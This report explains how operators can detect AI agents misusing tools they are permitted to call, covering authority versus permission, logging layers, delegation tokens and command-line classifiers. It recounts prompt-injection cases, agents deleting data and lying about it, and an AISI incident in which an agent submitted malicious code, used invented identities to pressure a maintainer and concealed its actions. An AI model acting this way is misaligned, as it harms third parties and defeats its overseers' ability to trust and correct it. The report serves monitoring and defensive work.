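# Detecting misuse of an AI agent's permitted tools

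## What misuse of permitted tools is, and why it is hard to see

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools over many steps, such as tools that read files, query a database, run commands or send email. Misuse of permitted tools is harm that an agent does through calls its operator allows. For example, an email assistant might forward private messages to a stranger, or a coding agent might delete a colleague's work while tidying up. This can happen because someone has planted instructions in what the agent reads, or because the agent goes too far in trying to help, makes a mistake, or has aims of its own. Such misuse is hard to see because the system accepted every call, so whoever monitors the agent has to judge whether the calls belong to the work the user asked for.

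A tool call is one request by the agent to a tool, and consists of the tool's name, its arguments and the response. A session is everything one agent reads, writes and does while working on one task (papers also say "trajectory" or "trace"). Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the choice of the next action as

$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, \mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}, M_t)$$

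where $f$ is the language model, $p$ is the user's prompt, $\mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}$ is the sequence of earlier actions with what came back from each, and $M_t$ is whatever memory the agent carries over from earlier tasks. So the user's request and the text of a stranger's web page enter the model side by side, as inputs to the same function. Much of the difficulty starts there.

Suppose a support department's agent has three tools: one reads refund tickets, one reads the customer list, and one sends email to any address. A user asks the agent to summarise the week's refund tickets and email the summary to a colleague, Dana. In an ordinary week, the agent reads the tickets, writes the summary and sends one email.

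### Permission and authority

Permission is what the system technically lets the agent do. Authority is what the user or operator meant the agent to do, and it is usually narrower. The refund agent has permission to read every customer's record and write to anyone, but its authority for this task covers only the tickets and messages to Dana. Operators leave gaps like this because they tend to set permissions once and then give the agent many different tasks, some of which require access to all the customer records.

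*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that a system's permissions can formally authorise an action that still violates the organisation's intent. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an authority failure and distinguishes it from a containment failure, in which the agent defeats a security control to widen its access. Bhushan's example of an authority failure comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), in which agents under test used internet access they already had against real people.

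The gap is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler on a commercial timesharing system. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its home directory, so the staff gave it a licence to write files there. The same directory held the billing file. A user who had learned that file's name gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The licence covered the whole directory, so every check passed and the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing file. Hardy argues that this happened because the compiler held authority from two sources, its licence and the user who invoked it, and had no way to specify which one it was using for a given write.

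*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies Hardy's story to agents. A user asks an agent to summarise invoices from an inbox, and one message contains text that asks for a payment. The agent passes this request, but not its own read-only restriction, to a second agent that handles finance. The payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment. The service at the end of the chain can authenticate its caller, but it cannot detect that a sentence in an email triggered the payment. Hardy's compiler at least behaved the same way every time, whereas an agent's decisions are probabilistic. The hostile request also reaches the agent as prose inside a document, rather than as a file name in a defined slot.

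Siu and colleagues conclude from cases like these that the security of an action depends on its context and cannot be judged from the action alone. Context here includes the request, the session so far, the agent's memory, the state of the systems it works on, which sources of text are authenticated, and who may access what. For example, an identical command to delete file 13 is housekeeping if the file's owner asked for it and sabotage if the instruction came from a web page.

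### Why lists of known bad things find nothing

Much conventional security software relies on signatures, which are stored descriptions of things already known to be bad, such as the hash (a short digital fingerprint) of a malicious file, the address of an attacker's server, or a telltale command. Signatures work well when the attacker has to bring something in from outside, but badly against living off the land, which means attacking a computer with the legitimate tools already installed on it.

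The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2024), writing with the NSA, the FBI and partner agencies abroad, explains why this misuse is hard to see. Administrators use these tools every day, so the files carry trusted hashes and valid digital signatures, and a defender who checks them learns only that the tool is genuine. Endpoint detection, the software that monitors programs, files and connections on a computer, may not raise an alert either, because vendors assume the tools are safe or administrators ask for exemptions to keep their own work from being blocked. Rules that look for bad commands instead of bad files can also miss misuse. For example, the Windows administration tool ntdsutil accepts `ac i ntds` as a short form of `activate instance ntds`, and a rule that looks for the long form misses the short one.

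The problem is even greater for the refund agent, because the email tool it uses to write to Dana is the same one it would use to write to an outsider, with the same hash. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an equivalent case for the company's coding agent, in which the same code upload can be routine or a leak, depending on whether the repository is private or public. Checking what the agent reads against a list of bad phrases is no more reliable. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns against filters that block wording such as "ignore previous instructions", because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack.

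ITPro's *AI agents could make living off the land attacks 'much more dangerous'* reports the view of Zeki Turedi of CrowdStrike, a security vendor with a commercial interest in the matter, that agents are a worse problem than scripting tools like PowerShell because they reach further into an organisation. It also cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68% of respondents said they could not accurately tell agent activity from human activity. In one respect, though, agent misuse seems easier to detect. An agent's session usually begins with a written request that a monitor can compare with each action, whereas an intruder at a command line leaves no statement of what the commands are for.

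### Four causes, and what each leaves in the record

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which a classifier, instead of the user, approves or blocks the coding agent's actions. It lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: the agent is "overeager" (this report calls this overreach), it makes an honest mistake, someone has hijacked it by prompt injection, or the model is misaligned. It adds that the defence in all four cases is to block the action. That is right for a classifier that judges one action at a time, but the cause still matters when deciding what to record and where to look, because the four leave quite different evidence. The cause also affects what needs to be done afterwards. A support team can delete a ticket that contains injected instructions, but a misaligned model will still have the same aims in the next session.

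**Prompt injection** means planting instructions in content the agent reads to redirect it from the user's task. In David C's example, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve the candidate. This works because a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data; it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes a user asking an email assistant to summarize a thread. One message in the thread asks for a reply with the full conversation and earlier attachments, and the assistant sends them. An attacker could use refund tickets just as well, since strangers write them.

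An injection leaves a foreign instruction in the record, in something the agent read before it acted. This helps a monitor, but finding an instruction is not enough, because harmless content can contain one too, such as a ticket that says "please send the confirmation to my new address". Siu and colleagues therefore call something an indirect injection only if the agent followed an instruction from an unauthorised source and the resulting action does not serve the user's objective. *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) states the underlying rule that untrusted content may inform the agent's reasoning but cannot authorise an action with outside effects. Under this rule, the fact that an email address is valid and appears in a document the agent read does not show that the agent was authorised to send to it, because the document had no authority to choose the recipient. The instruction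 may also be missing from the session. Sotiropoulos describes an attack on Gemini's long-term memory in which planted text was still shaping the agent's behaviour weeks later, so a monitor with only the later session would find a memory entry but not the page it came from.

**Overreach** is when an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and another that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. In these cases the monitor has no instruction from an outside party to find, and the reasoning trace (the text a model writes while working out what to do) doesn't help much either. Anthropic observes that there is no hostile reasoning to catch, and that the action looks like sensible problem-solving carried past a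 boundary. The evidence of overreach is that the user did not agree to the action anywhere in the session.

Such actions occur in real use. Anthropic had a model re-grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had already flagged. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, the agent had done something harmful that the user had not explicitly asked for, at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. The figure was 2.4% where the classifier decided which actions to approve. Because these sessions already looked suspicious, the figures don't measure how common overreach is in ordinary work. The grading also did not separate overreach from the other causes.

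In an **honest mistake**, the agent misjudges what its action will affect. For example, it may mistake a shared resource for a test copy, or someone else's branch for its own. A reviewer of the record may find that the agent's assumption contradicted a tool's output, or only that the agent never checked it. The line between a mistake and overreach is blurry. When a user told an agent "cancel my job", the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. It may have guessed the wrong target, but it also decided that a guess was good enough.

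A **misaligned model** pursues aims that its developer and user did not intend. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not see this in practice, though it tests each model for it before release. The aim comes from the model itself rather than from anything in the session, so a search of everything the agent read can find nothing suspicious. The reasoning trace may reveal the aim, but Anthropic's design accounts for the possibility that the model conceals it, which would leave only the action as evidence.

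An outside observer may have to guess why an agent misused a tool. Sotiropoulos lists an incident at the software company Replit under "rogue agents". A coding agent there invented a maintenance task for itself, deleted a production database and then, according to the chief executive, "hid it and lied about it". The deletion alone could be taken for a mistake, and only the false account afterwards suggests otherwise.

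### One task, four sessions

The refund task can go right or wrong in ways that are increasingly hard to tell apart from outside. In all four cases below, the user makes the same request and the agent makes only calls it has permission to make.

| Case | What the agent reads | Who gets email | What the agent sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (legitimate) | Tickets | Dana | An accurate summary |
| B | Tickets and customer list | Dana and an outside address | The summary to Dana, the customer list to the outsider |
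| C | Tickets and customer list | Dana | The summary, with confidential customer rows in it |
| D | Tickets | Dana | A deliberately false summary |

Case B visibly differs from case A, with an extra read and an unfamiliar recipient. Case C is subtler than the table's comparison with case A suggests. Some legitimate sessions also consult the customer list, for instance to check which refunds went to business accounts, and then email Dana a summary. Case C has the same calls in the same order and the same recipient as these sessions. It differs only in the body of the email, which contains rows (home addresses, say) that Dana should not see.

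In case D, the calls, the data and the recipient all match case A. Suppose a third of the tickets complain about one faulty product, but the summary reports hardly any of those complaints. Someone would have to compare the summary with the tickets to notice. Even then, the comparison would show only that the summary is false, because an accidental miscount could have produced the same email from the same tickets.

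The same case can have different causes. A planted line in a ticket is the obvious explanation for case B, but a misaligned model could act the same way unprompted. Case C might be overreach by an agent that thought Dana would find the details useful. Case D could come from a misaligned model or from a seller planting a request to play down complaints.

### Five measures of a monitor

Suppose the agent runs 10,000 refund sessions, ten of which are harmful in the same way as B, C or D, and a monitor flags eight of the harmful sessions and 100 legitimate ones.

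- The **base rate** is how common harmful cases are among all cases, here ten in 10,000, or 0.1%.
- The **false positive rate** is the share of legitimate sessions that the monitor flags, here 100 of 9,990, or about 1%.
- The **miss rate** is the share of harmful sessions that the monitor does not flag, here two of ten, or 20% (Anthropic says "false-negative rate", and it equals one minus recall).
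- **Precision** is the share of flagged sessions that are harmful, here eight of 108, or about 7%.
- **AUROC** applies to a monitor that gives each session a suspicion score, and is the chance that a random harmful session scores above a random legitimate one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

The same measures work for single actions, which is how Anthropic counts, but a rate per action is not comparable with a rate per session. Results also depend on the mix of cases in a test. A monitor that sees only tool names and recipients must give cases A and D the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5 on a test made up of those two cases, however well it does on case B.

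## Stating what the agent may do and recording what it does

A monitor cannot tell whether an action exceeds the agent's authority unless someone has stated what that authority is. The user's request gives a goal, and the login determines which systems the agent can reach, but both may leave out limits that a colleague would take for granted. Montenegro (2026) argues in *The Hard(er) Challenge in Agent Governance Is Authorization* that organisations authorise the goal, not the individual actions, and that software checking the agent as it runs cannot reconstruct an authorisation nobody recorded.

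### Writing authority down

Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, imagines a company rushing to launch a purchasing assistant. The team gives it an existing service account, a login meant for software, with broad purchasing permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find that the agent has awarded contracts without competition and changed suppliers' bank details during a routine to "fix" data. Some of its orders also broke the company's existing rules on delegated authority and purchasing categories. The account's permissions allowed these orders, and nobody had declared or enforced how much the agent could do on its own. Besides tighter permissions, Bradshaw wants each agent to have a named human sponsor, a bounded mandate, a declared degree of autonomy and a trail of evidence.

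For the refund agent, a statement that a program could check might look like this:

| Part | What the operator or user writes | What the monitor compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Summarise this week's refund tickets | The purpose of each call |
| Data | Read this week's tickets; look up account types in the customer list; put no customer rows in the email | Arguments and responses of each read, and the body of the email |
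| Destinations | Dana's address only | The recipient field |
| Irreversible actions | Send one email; ask before doing anything else that nobody can undo | The type and number of calls |
| Delegation | From the support manager to the refund agent, until the task ends; the agent may not pass it on | The identities attached to each call |

The line on data has to cover where the data may go as well as what the agent may read. Without the limit on where data may go, case C (customer rows in the email to Dana) would comply with the statement, because the agent had a good reason to open the customer list. Case D, the deliberately false summary, complies with every line that a program can check by looking up a field. Irreversible actions need their own line because they affect when the monitor must act. A reviewer can look into a suspicious read the next morning, but a suspicious email has to be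 stopped before it goes out.

It is hard to state in advance what an agent may do. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US standards agency NIST, ask how to give an agent only the access it needs when its actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". They also ask how to treat data that becomes more sensitive when an agent combines it from several sources. If the statement is too narrow, the agent keeps stopping to ask permission, and NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that users then learn to click "allow" without reading. It compares this to an attack in which criminals send login prompts to someone's phone until the person approves one. NIST mentions a partial remedy called a "flight plan", in which the user approves a set of intended actions once. Operators can also write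 standing limits that apply to every task, such as no email outside the company, and let the user's request determine the rest.

### Who delegated what to whom

The line on delegation requires three separate identities: the user who made the request, the agent that acts on it, and the workload, which is the particular running program in which the agent executes. Suppose the company runs forty copies of the refund agent. If an attacker breaks into one server, investigators can use the workload identity to tell which sessions to distrust. If a model update causes bad behaviour, they need the agent's identity and version. To find the person whose request started a session, they need the user's identity.

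Companies often merge the three. *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (Darinor, 2026) describes an agent that calls a customer database with its user's token, a digital credential that lets whoever holds it act for the user. The database then records the user as the caller. If a web page tricks the agent into exporting the customer list at 2 a.m., the security team sees an employee running a permitted export. NIST makes the same complaint about people who share passwords with agents or run agents under their own accounts on a laptop.

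OAuth, the usual standard for letting one service act on a user's behalf, has had part of the solution since January 2020. Its extension RFC 8693 lets a token identify both the person who delegated, in the field `sub`, and whoever is acting for that person, in the field `act`. For workloads, NIST points to SPIFFE, which issues cryptographic identities to running programs. NIST also recommends tokens that expire quickly, work with only one service and require proof that the caller holds a matching key, so that a thief cannot use a stolen token without the key. In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens.

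Delegation gets harder when one agent hands work to another. The safe rule is that authority may shrink at each step but never grow, which NIST and Bhushan call attenuation. If $A_1$ is the set of actions the first agent may take for a task, and $P_2$ is the set the second agent has permission to take in general, then the second agent's authority for that task is at most

$$A_2 = A_1 \cap P_2$$

In the invoice example, the first agent could only read invoices, while the finance agent could also make payments. The intersection of their permissions contains only reading invoices, so a payment service that enforced the rule would refuse the payment, even though the finance agent makes payments every day for other people. For this to work, the request has to carry the restriction. NIST cites Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, as one way to do this. Bhushan proposes that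 the service evaluate the user, agent, workload, task, action, resource, context and chain of delegation together at the time of each action.

Attenuation would have stopped that payment, but it does little about misuse of the authority the agent still has. A valid chain of tokens shows that an action came from the support manager's request, but not whether the manager would have wanted it. The standards are also unfinished. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports over 600 formal responses to NIST's concept paper, and Darinor says nobody enforces the delegation chain yet.

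OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, has a draft standard for where a monitor can observe and interrupt an agent. The *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* began at the security company Zenity and moved to OWASP in September 2026, according to Forkast. Version 0.1.0 defines hooks, which are points where the agent's software sends a message to a separate "Guardian". There are hooks for user messages, for tool calls before and after they run, for writes to memory, and for the start and end of a subagent's work. The Guardian can allow, deny or modify the step, ask for approval, or defer the decision. The draft also has a field for the session's intent, with a rule against changing it later. The authority statement would fit well in this field, but the field is optional, so a company can comply with the standard without giving the Guardian anything to compare the actions with.

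### Five layers of record

Once the operator has written down what the agent may do, the monitor needs a record of what the agent did. Operators can collect this record in several places, which differ in what they reveal and how much control the agent has over them.

The lowest layer consists of operating-system events, which endpoint detection software collects. They show which programs started, what started them, their command lines, and the files and connections they opened. This matters for coding agents because a single tool call can run a script that starts twenty other programs. However, the events do not include the user's request, and they reveal almost nothing about the refund agent if its email tool runs on another company's servers. Collecting them also raises privacy concerns, because command lines can contain passwords and the software records whatever else the employee does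 on the machine. An agent with ordinary rights cannot change events that have already gone to a central server, but one with administrator rights might be able to stop the collection.

Network records give the destination, time and volume of each connection. The operator can collect them outside the agent's machine, where the agent cannot delete them. The agent can still disguise a destination by sending traffic through a relay. Encryption hides the content, so an email to Dana and one to a stranger both appear as connections to the same mail service, and case B might differ from case A only in volume. A company can decrypt traffic at its own gateway, but it then also collects employees' passwords and private messages.

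A monitor cannot find case C without the tool arguments and responses, which contain the email's recipient and body. They still may not show what the tool did internally, and a tool can return a false or incomplete response. Logging them also creates a privacy risk, since a full log of the refund agent's reads is a second copy of the customer data. To limit this risk, Joch, a small open-source project, can remove personal data before archiving and keep only a sample of sessions. Sampling works poorly for rare misuse. If ten of 10,000 sessions are harmful and the operator keeps a random 10%, the sample will contain only one harmful session on average. The agent chooses the arguments but cannot rewrite the log if a gateway between agent and tool keeps it. The log is much weaker evidence if the agent's own software writes it to a folder where the agent can edit files.

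User messages are the best evidence of what the user authorized, because they contain the request and any later approvals. They omit what the user said in a meeting or assumed was obvious, and a scheduled agent may have no recent message at all. They can also contain private information, so access to them needs to be tightly restricted. If the system stores each message on arrival, the agent cannot change the original, but it can still change the meaning when it restates the message later. In a long session, the software may replace earlier conversation with a summary written by the model, and a subagent usually receives its instructions from another agent instead of the user. The record must keep the user's own words separate from these restatements, or a monitor may mistake an agent's paraphrase for permission.

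Reasoning traces can reveal a purpose that appears in no other layer, such as an intention to conceal something. They repeat whatever personal data the model was working with, so logging them intrudes on privacy as much as logging the tool records does. The agent also has more control over this layer than over any other, because the model writes the traces and can leave out reasons for its actions.

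The records that are hardest for an agent to falsify tend to reveal the least about its purpose, with stored user messages as the main exception. This is a good reason to keep several layers of records and link them. *0033 Observability*, a design document from Kubernetes, the widely used project for running software across many servers, proposes passing a user identifier and an agent identifier with each request so that records from different services can be matched. The user identifier can be obfuscated where privacy requires it.

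Operators can make later tampering detectable with a hash chain, which the Agent Control Standard requires. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. In a simple chain, each entry's fingerprint also covers the one before it:

$$h_i = \mathrm{SHA256}(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the $i$-th entry and $\|$ means joining the two pieces of text. Editing entry 5 changes $h_5$ and every fingerprint after it. An intruder who controls the whole log can hide an edit by recomputing those fingerprints, unless someone has kept a recent one elsewhere. In the standard's basic version, the chain only has to cover a description of each step, such as its type, and not the content of the request. An operator who wants proof that nobody altered the recorded email body needs the optional audit profile, which adds a fingerprint of that content. Even then, the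 chain does not check whether the record was accurate when the system made it.

### A trusted coding agent on a developer's laptop

A case from July 2026 shows how much an investigator can learn from the lower layers alone. Analysts at Elastic, which sells endpoint detection software, followed two separate leads to the same macOS laptop, where a developer was using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. One lead was a domain with a bad reputation, and the other was a group of behavioural alerts.

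On 23 July, command-line programs running under Claude Code used a username and password to log in to a web address at a free tunnel service, and downloaded spending figures. A tunnel service gives a program on a laptop a public internet address without any change to the firewall. The session also opened a second tunnel and installed LaunchAgents, the macOS mechanism for starting programs automatically, to keep the tunnels and the application behind them running. Some sessions had started with a setting that skips approval prompts, so there were fewer human decisions to review afterwards.

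This looks a lot like an intrusion. A program sent a password through an anonymous address, contacted that address repeatedly until it answered, as malware does when it checks in with its controller, and arranged to survive a restart. But a developer who wanted to reach an advertising dashboard from elsewhere might have asked the agent to do all of this. The program would then have been checking whether the dashboard was up yet, and the login would be the developer's own. Elastic does not decide whether this was an intrusion or a developer's request.

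Single events were unreliable evidence of either misuse or legitimate use. The endpoint software had flagged commercial VPN programs on the laptop as malicious, but Elastic thinks those alerts may be noise. A command that printed Claude Code's own access token from the macOS password store looked alarming but was documented behaviour of the product. The tunnel's bad reputation was also inconclusive, because attackers and developers use the same free services. Elastic found the order of events more useful. Publishing a local application and then logging in to its new address fits a developer's test fairly well.

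Elastic therefore advises analysts to reconstruct the session before deciding what happened, but not to dismiss serious alerts just because a trusted agent is the parent program. The most helpful record would be the developer's request. If the developer had typed "put my dashboard online so I can check it from home", most of the sequence would make sense. If the commands had first appeared in a web page the agent read, the same sequence would be evidence of prompt injection. Even if the request was innocent, the tunnel could still expose an administrative application to the internet, and the developer may not have had the company's permission to do that.

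### The AI Security Institute incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had access to its agents' sessions but still learned of a serious incident from network traffic. The institute tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent must solve a security challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. In July 2026 it was comparing a new range with an existing one, in 122 runs across seven models. Virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems. The institute had allowed internet access, partly so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full abilities.

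On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. They ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert. Over the following hours and days, staff used automated scanning of the transcripts and expert review to reconstruct what had happened in all the runs.

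They found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. These figures shouldn't be treated as rates for the two models, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public site, and later agents found and used them.

In the most serious sequence, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get the malicious code accepted, used invented identities to pressure a maintainer, and hid what it had done when someone challenged it. Agents also sent harmful files to real people and planted instructions for other AI systems. A maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting real-world harm, though it says several cases came close.

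The network alert was lucky, because it depended on the agent using Tor to get around some of the restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the project. If the agent had used only ordinary connections, general monitoring might well have raised no alarm, since the agents were allowed on the internet. The transcripts made it possible to get from one strange data transfer to a list of 19 actions. They also contained evidence of intent. Willison (2026) reproduces part of the technical report in which a summary of the model's reasoning shows it planning to make support from a second account look independent. The same material suggests that the agent had picked the project by mistake, thinking it was connected to the task.

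AISI cautions that the test conditions were unlike those in which the public uses these models, and that the number of events was small. Some misconfigured task prompts led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not succeed within the intended scope. This cannot fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs agents acted the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI is also unsure when, or whether, the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, quotes the technical report's statement that the agents had not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet".

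Experts disagree about how much of this to blame on the models. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks". Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, is more worried, because agents from several developers have now chosen routes their operators had not authorised. Experts disagree less about the monitoring. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says, "You just don't test without monitoring", and Hobbhahn, who defends the experiment as reasonable practice, still thinks purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

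AISI is now building monitoring that can flag or block actions outside a test's scope while the test runs. It is adding finer network controls to its cyber ranges, and staff will have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. Test designers will assume that a capable model may exceed its remit, and will check that each task can be solved by the intended route. The institute plans an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It is also auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed, but it can check only what it recorded.

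## Lessons from attacks that use a computer's own tools

Companies had to look for misuse of permitted tools long before they had AI agents. An intruder who "lives off the land" runs the same programs as the administrators, often from an administrator's account, so defenders have to judge from the commands whether something is wrong. Their methods are an obvious starting point for monitoring agents, and are already used on many of them, because developers run coding agents on laptops with endpoint detection installed.

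### Rules about commands and their parents

Attackers often use features of a tool that administrators rarely need. The Windows program certutil manages security certificates, but it can also download files from the internet. A rule can ignore most uses of certutil and raise an alert only when the arguments specify a download. CISA recommends that defenders first learn how their own organisation uses each tool, because it may run only with one particular command line or under one user's account. A rule can then raise an alert on any other use.

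Attackers disguise their commands to get past these rules. They may rename `net.exe` to `net2.exe` or encode a command in Base64, which turns it into an unreadable string of characters. CISA advises defenders to look for signs of disguise. Most Microsoft tools carry their original name inside the file, so a program whose file name doesn't match it is worth checking, as is a command full of escape characters.

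The program that started a command (its parent) can matter as much as the command. Administrators often run `whoami`, which prints the name of the current user. But if Microsoft Word opens a command shell that runs `whoami`, someone has probably opened a malicious document, because Word has no ordinary reason to do this. CISA suggests alerts for such combinations of parent program and command, and for when non-technical employees suddenly start using a command prompt.

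CISA also recommends that defenders combine several records before deciding whether activity is malicious. Its example is ntdsutil, which can copy the database of hashed passwords for everyone on a Windows network. An investigator would check the command line, the files the command created, the special privileges it used, who had logged in, and whether data left the network soon afterwards. Even so, CISA warns that no method is foolproof. Its own red teams, who attack networks with permission, often use built-in tools in this way, and defenders rarely detect it.

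Two of these ideas work less well for agents. A parent-child rule relies on the parent having no reason to start a shell, but a coding agent starts shells routinely. CISA expects automated tool use to be "predictably bounded" by time of day, machines and the accounts it can affect. A nightly scan for security holes fits this description, but an agent picks its commands as it works and may do something new for each task.

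### A classifier for single commands

Experts write rules like these by hand, and the rules also match many legitimate commands. In *Living-Off-The-Land Command Detection Using Active Learning*, Ongun, Tian and colleagues (2021) instead tried to learn from examples how malicious commands differ from legitimate ones. They used data from Microsoft's endpoint detection product and studied five Windows tools that attackers misuse, including certutil and bitsadmin, which manages file transfers. Their system judges each command together with the command line of its parent process, but ignores longer sequences of commands.

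Suppose someone runs `bitsadmin /transfer job7 https://example.com/a.exe`, which downloads a program. The system first splits the command at spaces and punctuation marks into the tokens `bitsadmin`, `transfer`, `job7`, `https`, `example`, `com`, `a` and `exe`. It also keeps the punctuation marks as tokens because they help show how the command is structured. It replaces any token made up only of digits with a general "number" token.

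Next, the system turns each token into an embedding, here a list of 16 numbers. It learns the embeddings from millions of unlabelled commands, so that tokens that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers. Ongun and colleagues compared two methods, word2vec and fastText. Word2vec gives every token outside its dictionary the same embedding, labelled "rare". FastText builds embeddings from fragments of words, so it can produce one for `job7` even if it has only seen `job`.

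The system then scores how suspicious each token is. It does this with a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each sort examples into groups by asking a series of simple questions. In training, every token inherits the label of the command it came from. The score is

$$\mathrm{score}(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P_i(\text{malicious} \mid w)$$

where $w$ is the token together with the name of the tool, $N$ is the number of trees, and $P_i$ is the share of malicious examples in the group where tree $i$ puts $w$. The tool's name matters because a token may be harmless with one tool and suspicious with another. With certutil, `%temp%` (the folder for temporary files) scored 1 and `install` scored 0.01. Some other high scores are less reassuring. The tokens `aptsimulator` and `attackiq` also scored 1, but they come from red-team exercises, and a real intruder is unlikely to type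 them.

Commands differ in length, so the system condenses each command's tokens into a list of fixed size. For each of the 16 dimensions of the token embeddings, it takes the minimum, the maximum and an average that gives suspicious tokens more weight. It adds the three highest token scores, the number of tokens, the number of rare tokens and the name of the tool. A final classifier uses the resulting 58 numbers to decide whether the command is benign or a malicious use of one of the five tools.

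Training requires labels, and an analyst's time is expensive, so the system chooses which commands the analyst should look at. It ranks them by two scores:

$$U(x) = -(p_1 - p_2), \qquad A(x) = -\sum_j \log P(x_j \mid c)$$

$U$ measures uncertainty and is highest when $p_1$ and $p_2$, the probabilities of the two most likely classes, are almost equal. $A$ measures how unusual the command $x$ is among those in its predicted class $c$, where $x_j$ is the $j$-th of the 58 numbers that represent $x$. Labels for uncertain commands correct the boundary between classes, while unusual commands may reveal a new kind of attack. The system selects some uncertain and some unusual commands from every class so that the analyst does not spend most of their time on the most common one.

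With fastText, the average F1 was 0.96 and the average false positive rate was 0.020, according to the paper's table of results (the accompanying text swaps the two methods' false positive rates). F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall, and it is high only if both are high. In a simulation that began with ten labelled commands, about 160 labels were enough for recall of at least 0.97 on every tool. Choosing commands this way gave an F1 of 0.85 after ten rounds, compared with 0.80 for choosing them at random.

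### From test sets to live traffic

The false positive rate of 0.020 was measured only on commands that had already matched hand-written rules for suspicious patterns. Ongun and colleagues labelled 1,987 of these commands, and the 454 benign ones were the rules' false alarms. The rate might be lower on ordinary commands, most of which look nothing like an attack, but Ongun and colleagues did not test this. Precision would probably fall in ordinary use, where malicious commands are far rarer than the 77% in this dataset.

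The classifier also performed poorly on msbuild, a tool that builds and runs programs. A command such as `msbuild.exe pshell.xml` names a file, but the harmful code is inside that file. Even security experts sometimes could not tell from the command line whether such a command was malicious. Ongun and colleagues suggest adding context, such as network activity and the full tree of programs that led to the command.

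*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (Stamp, 2022) covered more tools, with a separate model for each of 16. The benign commands came from the computers of a partner organisation's clients, and the malicious ones came mainly from LOLBAS, a public catalogue of ways to abuse Windows tools. To help the models generalise beyond the catalogue's examples, Stamp replaced every web address with the same token and did something similar for file names. The models score each token along with its neighbours, and a command's score is its highest token score.

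The average F1 was 0.994. In another test, on a virtual machine, the models detected all 83 malicious commands, while Windows Defender detected eight, though some of the 83 came from the training data. Stamp then ran the models on a live stream of clients' commands and got far more false positives than expected. Stamp attributes this to malicious commands being so rare that even a small false positive rate produces mostly false alerts. Stamp advises against raising alerts from such a model without further filtering.

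Classifiers can also miss attacks that differ from their training examples. In *SENTINEL*, Shoeb, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested this with commands from Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored campaign that used computers' own tools inside American infrastructure. They kept these commands out of the training data and tested on 50 of them, along with 50 legitimate commands that used the same tools. A classifier built on the language model BERT had been 99.3% accurate on the validation data, but it caught only 58% of the Volt Typhoon commands. The validation data contained 15 benign commands for every malicious one, so a classifier that never flagged anything would have been about 94% accurate.

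SENTINEL caught 94% of the malicious commands but also flagged 10% of the legitimate ones. That false-alarm rate would be far too high in ordinary use, although Shoeb and colleagues deliberately picked legitimate commands that resembled the attacks. Both figures are rough because the test used only 50 commands of each kind. SENTINEL adds two components. One reads commands character by character, which helps with disguised text. The other considers up to five commands from the same hour together, since `whoami`, `net user`, `reg query` and `ntdsutil` are each routine but can form an attack in combination. This second component added just two percentage points of accuracy, but the training data included only 355 malicious sequences.

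Google runs detectors of this kind on a much larger scale. *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (Momeni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, in which deliberately loose rules flag anything that might be an attack and a classifier then removes most of the false alarms. Examples of real attacks are scarce, so a language model writes the initial training data. An analyst describes the attack, and the model lists different ways to carry it out and writes commands for each. A language model then checks the commands and rejects implausible ones. This produced 10,000 malicious and 10,000 benign commands per type of attack in about 20 minutes.

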